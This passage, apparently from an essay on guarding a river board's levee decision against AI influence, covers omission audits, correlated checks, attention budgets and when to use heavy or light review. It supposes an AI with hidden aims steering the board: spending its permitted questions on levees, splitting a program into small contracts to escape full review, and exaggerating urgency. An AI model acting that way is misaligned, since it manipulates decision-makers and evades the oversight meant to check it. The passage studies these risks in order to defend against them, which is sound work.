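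$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one auditor lists 12 options and a second lists 10, with 8 on both lists, the first auditor found 80 percent of the second's list. The first auditor's 12 options are therefore probably about 80 percent of all the options, which puts the total at about 15. Together the auditors named 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so about one option is missing from both lists.

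| Options on both lists | Different options named | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

With lists this short, the estimate is unstable. If the auditors' lists had three options in common instead of four, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 40, and if they had five in common, it would fall to 24. The board can use the estimate to decide whether to keep searching, but not as a count.

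The estimate also depends on what counts as the same option. If a clerk doesn't notice that "elevate homes" and "put houses on stilts" are the same option, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Two such mistakes would turn the first row of the table into the second. An auditor who splits one levee plan into four variants can also distort the estimate. The clerk should merge variants and remove impossible options before counting.

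### Why similar auditors make the estimate too low

Auditors who work separately can still think of many of the same options. Suppose there are 30 options, 15 obvious and 15 obscure. Each auditor has a 70 percent chance of listing any obvious option and a 10 percent chance of listing any obscure one. On average, each auditor lists 12 options, 10.5 obvious and 1.5 obscure.

Both have a 0.49 chance of listing a given obvious option and a 0.01 chance of listing a given obscure one. They therefore share about $15 \times 0.49 + 15 \times 0.01 = 7.5$ options, and the estimated total is $12 \times 12 / 7.5 = 19.2$. Together they name 16.5 different options on average, so the board would conclude that about 3 are missing when the true figure is 13.5.

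More generally, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two auditors' chances of listing an option, with averages $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ over all the options. For typical lists, the estimate is about

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(p_1,p_2)}{\bar p_1 \bar p_2}}.$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}(p_1,p_2)$, is positive when options that come easily to one auditor also come easily to the other. The estimate is then too low, for much the same reason that advisors with correlated errors count as fewer independent advisors. In the extreme case, where two copies of a model produce the same 12 options, the formula gives $12 \times 12 / 12 = 12$. This implies that no options are missing, however many there really are.

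Sampling one model repeatedly is therefore a poor way to run this audit. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, ten varied samples from the same model together contained at most 55 percent of the correct entries. An estimate based on such samples could be close to the number of entries the model tends to produce rather than the full number. Different models may also share gaps, as the five models did when they missed many of the rarer arguments in the newspaper debates.

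Auditors with opposite specialties can make the estimate too high. A levee engineer and an ecologist might list few of the same options because they cover different parts of the field, even if together they cover nearly all of it. This is the safer mistake for the board because it leads to more searching. The combined list is also likely to be longer. An insurer or a resident of the town downstream might therefore be a better second auditor than another language model.

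### What people notice about an incomplete list

Board members can't count on sensing that something is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had branches such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and one for "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a version with three main branches removed.

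Removing a branch from a diagram of car problems doesn't change how often those problems occur, so if the missing branches would have accounted for 40 of the 100 cases, people should move those 40 to "all other problems". They did not make the full adjustment. Fischhoff and colleagues reported that experienced mechanics, like students, were insensitive to the omissions. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

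A line for "other options" at the end of an AI's report will therefore do little to make the board consider raising the houses. Members should write down their own options before they read the report, because the report's categories may limit what they think of afterwards.

People can still add to an AI audit because they miss different kinds of errors than AI does. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but found only a quarter to a third of each. The AI judges had a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

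### A legal duty to study alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970 (Behimer and Courchesne, 2026, *NEPA Without CEQ*), requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and alternatives to them. An agency does not have to choose the least harmful option, but according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, information about a project's design and alternatives has affected the agency's decision in many instances.

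The duty comes from the act itself, but the government has removed many of the rules that put it into practice. The White House Council on Environmental Quality revoked its government-wide rules in February 2025 and made the repeal final on January 8, 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The Interior Department rescinded more than 80 percent of its own rules in February 2026 and moved its policies to a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). The Agriculture Department issued a final rule in April. The Harvard program reports that several agencies now use non-binding guidance, and that new procedures may limit public comment and make publishing a draft environmental statement optional.

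Courts also defer more to agencies. The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025, and Orrick's *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations Path to NEPA Reform* (2026) explains that federal guidance reads the decision as requiring "substantial deference" to reasonable agency choices. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 cases published after the ruling and reported a 92 percent success rate for agencies.

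Under NEPA, the agency proposing a project also lists the alternatives to it, so the list can be skewed just as an AI's can. An agency that wants a levee can describe the other options briefly or choose ones that nobody would prefer. Public comment on a draft lets outsiders name a missing option, and a court can make the agency consider it. Recent changes have weakened both safeguards. A river board that wants a similar duty to work should publish its list of options before it decides, and let someone outside the project require it to respond when an option is missing.

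The law's history also shows that such a duty can have drawbacks. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) quotes the White House council's 1978 complaint that the environmental statement had tended to become "an end in itself", and the Supreme Court's criticism that opponents use the law to stop or slow construction. If anyone could reopen the levee decision by naming another option, the town might go through several flood seasons without protection. The board can set a closing date for suggestions and reopen the list only for an option that could plausibly beat its current choice.

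### False alarms and judgments of importance

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose 30 out of 100 AI reports omit something important, and an auditor's method is as accurate as Fox and colleagues' separate questions were on the constructed notes. The method would flag about 7 of the 30 flawed reports and 2 of the 70 complete ones, so most flags would be worth investigating. But about 23 of the roughly 91 reports that passed would still have an important omission, so passing the audit would lower the risk of one only from 30 to 25 percent.

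The auditor could also flag less important omissions. When Fox and colleagues did this, detection rose to 59.0 percent, but the method also flagged 35.7 percent of the complete notes. In the example, it would catch 18 flawed reports and wrongly flag 25 complete ones. If the board added every missing fact, the report would become too long for members to find the important facts. Limiting the number of candidates, as OmitEHR does, makes the workload predictable. Ten candidates at five minutes each take 50 minutes, however long the source is.

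People also disagree about which omissions matter. The two clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's candidates gave different verdicts on 28 percent of them. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models barely agreed on how important the same details were, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models from different developers reached 0.66, but that test used different models and mostly different items.

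The board can write such a rubric before the audit begins. Members might classify a missing fact as critical if it could change which option they choose, and as supporting if it would change only the cost or the timetable. If they waited until they had seen the omissions, they could dismiss as a detail any fact that weakened their favorite option.

The rubric also limits the auditor's own influence. An auditor who reports every gap in the case for levees but few in the case for restoration can steer the board as effectively as the original AI could. The board should have the auditor search every option in the same way and list the omissions judged unimportant, so that a second person can check a sample.

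## How the defenses combine and what they cost together

The order of the five defenses matters because running one can undermine another. Once board members have read the AI's report, they can't list options free of its influence. Similarly, agreement between two advisors is weaker evidence if they have already read each other's answers.

### The levee decision from start to finish

The river authority's board could combine the defenses like this:

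1. Before any AI output arrives, the board writes its questions, its fallback plan and its members' private notes. A staff engineer and an insurer separately list options, which begins the omission audit. They add raised houses to levees, restoration and buyouts.
2. Three advisors answer the board's questions in separate sessions. Two recommend levees and one recommends restoration. A staff member finds that they counted costs over different periods.
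3. AI debaters, one for each option still in contention, argue over the disputed frames. These are the period for counting costs and the weight of the harm downstream. The board then drafts a decision.
4. The board opens the stronger AI's own list of suggested questions. An auditor compares the draft summary with the automatic log of certified results and adds any critical fact that is missing.
5. A stand-in panel reads two equivalent versions of the finished summary. If the panel's choices differ, the board discusses why before it votes.

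The rewording test comes last because it needs a fixed text. If the auditor added the downstream flooding to the summary after the panel had read it, the board would have to find new readers for the new version.

### What each defense covers

In this table, "covers" means that a defense directly addresses a channel of influence, though it may still fail there.

| Channel | Questions set by people or a trusted model | Independent advisors | Invariance check | Debate | Omission audit |
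|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Covers | Misses | Misses | In part | In part |
| Results reported | In part | Covers | Misses | In part | Covers |
| Options listed | In part | In part | Misses | Misses | Covers |
| Wording and explanation | Misses | In part | Covers equivalence frames | Covers emphasis frames | Misses |

The five defenses therefore do not all protect against the same problem. If the board asks how high the levees should be, three advisors will answer that question and the panel will read two fair versions of the answer. Only the first defense directly addresses which question to ask, so the board should take particular care with it.

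### Why another check may add little

Safety engineers call the use of several overlapping protections defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it depends on the protections failing independently. If ten protections each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time.

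Real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose three checks each miss 30 percent of problems. If they are independent, all three miss $0.3^3$, or 2.7 percent. Now suppose that a shared blind spot defeats all three in 10 percent of cases, while each still misses 30 percent overall. In the other 90 percent of cases, each check's miss rate $q$ must satisfy

$$0.1 + 0.9q = 0.3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx 0.222.$$

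If the checks are independent in those other cases, the share of problems that all three miss is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222^3 \approx 0.11.$$

The board would let through about 11 percent of problems, four times as many as it would expect from independent checks. Further checks with the same blind spot barely help:

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
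| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

A weaker check can catch more of the remaining problems than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons than the existing checks. A fourth check that missed half of all problems, independently of the first three, would cut the share of problems missed by every check from 11 to 5.5 percent. Adding checks also increases false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 10 percent of sound decisions, together they will flag about 27 percent of them.

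Using similar models for several defenses is one likely cause of shared failure. The board might use the same trusted model to suggest questions, list options and write the alternative wordings, because it is cheap and already installed. If that model consistently omits towns downstream, all three steps will leave them out. Dung and Mai found a similar pattern among seven techniques for making AI systems safe. The easiest to adopt shared almost all their weaknesses because they relied on the same way of training models. This comparison is a theoretical judgment and covers different techniques from the five defenses.

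The same human judges can also fail repeatedly. In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues tested, a debater could gain votes through added length, jargon, faulty logic or an early anchor, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect, though the effect was clear only when the researchers pooled all four styles. If the board's members both judge the debate and weigh the advisors' reports, technical-sounding prose could sway them both times. Replacing the members with AI judges might not help. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI models, and those debates then shifted people's verdicts too.

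A third kind of shared failure can arise when one organization chooses every component. At the authority, an engineering department that has built levees for fifty years might pick the advisors, write the questions and recruit the panel. If the board let the town downstream choose one advisor and one auditor, that would probably add more independence than having the same department choose a fourth model.

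### The limits of human attention

The defenses produce more text for people to read and more disputes for them to settle. A rough budget for the levee decision, with assumed times for each step, might look like this:

| Work | Assumption | Hours of people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Five people for two hours | 10 |
| Listing options and auditing | Two people for two hours, then ten possible omissions at five minutes each | 5 |
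| Comparing advisors | Twelve disagreements at half an hour each | 6 |
| Judging debates | Two disputes, seven judges, half an hour each | 7 |
| Testing the wording | 340 readers for 15 minutes | 85 |
| Total | | 113 |

The panel accounts for three quarters of the hours, but the authority can pay strangers to do that work. The other 28 hours fall on people who know the river or have to make the decision, and those people are harder to replace.

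Anthropic's workforce shows how quickly AI output can outgrow the time available to read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It describes human attention as the bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that reading a week of their own agents' output would take one person 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

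*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for people. An idle agent is not necessarily a problem, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But supervising agents takes up a growing share of people's work. According to Business Today, setting up, directing and monitoring AI systems grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

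One way to protect people's attention is to limit how often an AI may interrupt them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits with eight models on customer-service tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers measured the burden on users by counting questions and adding a penalty for those that were hard to read or not worth asking.

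| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Share of the benefit from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16 percent. Having agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced it by another 13 percent when added to the fixed limits, with little loss in performance. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found pointless questions tiring, but question length made little difference.

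The users in these tests were simulated, and the agents had no hidden aims. An AI that aimed to get levees built could use its three permitted questions to steer the board toward them. The river authority should therefore apply the limit to everything that reaches the board, including the auditor's findings and the advisors' disagreements, and have a staff member choose what to include.

Attention is also limited by how much effort people are willing to make. Cognitive forcing measures interrupt quick acceptance of advice, for example by making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these measures reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But in a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such measures failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy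 effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. If board members had to write private notes before every minor purchase, they would probably soon write them without thinking.

### The case for a light procedure

A warning takes very little effort and can substantially reduce an AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the notice, people moved an average of 8.4 points toward the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The notice reduced that shift by 48 percent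 and did not significantly lower trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further benefit.

Some decisions may need even less protection. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change what they gave. People may already know how generous they want to be, but few have a settled view on how to weight farms in a statistical analysis.

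Requiring approval at every step can also waste effort. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports that Anthropic advises against it because it adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. People already intervene less as agents improve. In late 2025, Anthropic found that its coding agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less is reasonable when tests can show whether the code works, but no such test can determine whether the board should count costs over thirty years or a hundred.

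### The case for a heavy procedure

A warning would probably not be enough for the levee decision. Even if it halved the 72-point effect in Anthropic's trial, 36 points would remain. Orchinik and Rand's participants had stated a position for the AI to argue against, but most of the analysts had not. A warning also can't add a missing option to the list.

The board also can't reserve heavy checks for cases where its members distrust the AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparable stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35 to 59 percent, although the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. People noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy, correct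 or intelligent. These ratings therefore would not have shown where the AI had the most influence.

### Matching the checks to the stakes

A board can decide how much checking is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the loss it should prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that AI influence would lead to the wrong choice, and $L$ the loss that the board could not recover afterwards. If a further check lowers the share of such problems that get through from $M_1$ to $M_2$, it is worth adding when its cost $c$ satisfies

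$$c < p\,L\,(M_1 - M_2).$$

Suppose the wrong flood plan would cost the town \$10 million and AI influence has a 10 percent chance of causing that mistake. The three checks with the shared blind spot would stop 89 percent of such mistakes, which is worth about \$890,000. A fourth check of the same kind would add only about \$7,700, while the weaker, independent one would add about \$55,000. At \$100 an hour, the 113 hours in the budget above would cost \$11,300.

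For a purchase where a mistake would waste \$2,000, the same three checks would be worth less than \$180. The 10 percent chance is a guess, but the two decisions differ so much that the board doesn't need a precise figure.

Reversibility matters because $L$ includes only what the board can't recover. If it rents the wrong pump for a month, it loses a month's rent and can choose again. It can't easily undo a levee or return a family to a demolished house. The board might use three levels:

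| Decision | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | Renting a pump for a month | A standing warning and one table that covers every option |
| Costly or hard to reverse, but not both | A five-year maintenance contract with an exit clause | The board's own questions, a second advisor and a short search for missing options |
| Costly and hard to reverse | Levees, restoration or buyouts | All five defenses |

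The AI should not choose whether a decision gets the full procedure or the light one, because it could split a levee program into twenty contracts, each small enough to avoid the full procedure, or describe the choice of flood model as a technical detail. The board should classify a choice by the largest decision that depends on it. The board can also put a few randomly chosen small decisions through the full procedure to check whether the light one is missing much.

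### Good suggestions that arrive late

Withholding the stronger AI's suggestions protects the board from its influence, but some of those suggestions will be good. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, even agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31 percent of the requirements that the simulated shoppers had not disclosed. A strict limit can therefore worsen an existing shortage of relevant information.

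The board could lose much of the benefit if it reads the AI's suggestions only after months of work on a draft. Its members may dismiss a warning about the town downstream because acting on it would mean starting again. If they do start again, the town may go another flood season without protection.

A fast route for urgent suggestions would reduce this loss, but the AI should not decide what is urgent. Hochstein quotes an engineer whose agents asked for help with trivial problems as insistently as with emergencies. An AI with its own aims could exaggerate urgency on purpose. The board could instead have a staff member read the list early and pass on only claims that someone can check within a day and that concern either danger to life or a false assumption in the board's questions.

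The staff member should also keep a record of the suggestions the board rejects. If a yearly review finds that several of them would have prevented a serious mistake, the board is filtering too strictly.

### Tests of the defenses in combination

No published study appears to have tested all five defenses together. Carro and colleagues come closest, because they compared debate judged by one person with votes and group discussion, including groups of one person and two AI models. But all of their conditions tested ways of judging factual claims, and none combined debate with questions set in advance, a rewording test or a search for missing options.

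A direct test could build on Anthropic's trial. Its researchers, Herdağdelen and colleagues, call for ways to measure how much experts defer to AI. Testing every combination of five defenses would take 32 groups, but testing two would need only four. One group of analysts would work as before, a second would write its questions and analysis plan first, a third would consult a second advisor, and a fourth would do both.

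Suppose each defense alone halved the 72-point effect to 36 points. If the second defense also halved what the first left, the two together would reduce the effect to 18 points. If the effect stayed near 36 with both in place, the second defense would add almost nothing. The researchers could also make one of the two options clearly better in some tasks, to see how often the defenses led analysts to reject good advice.
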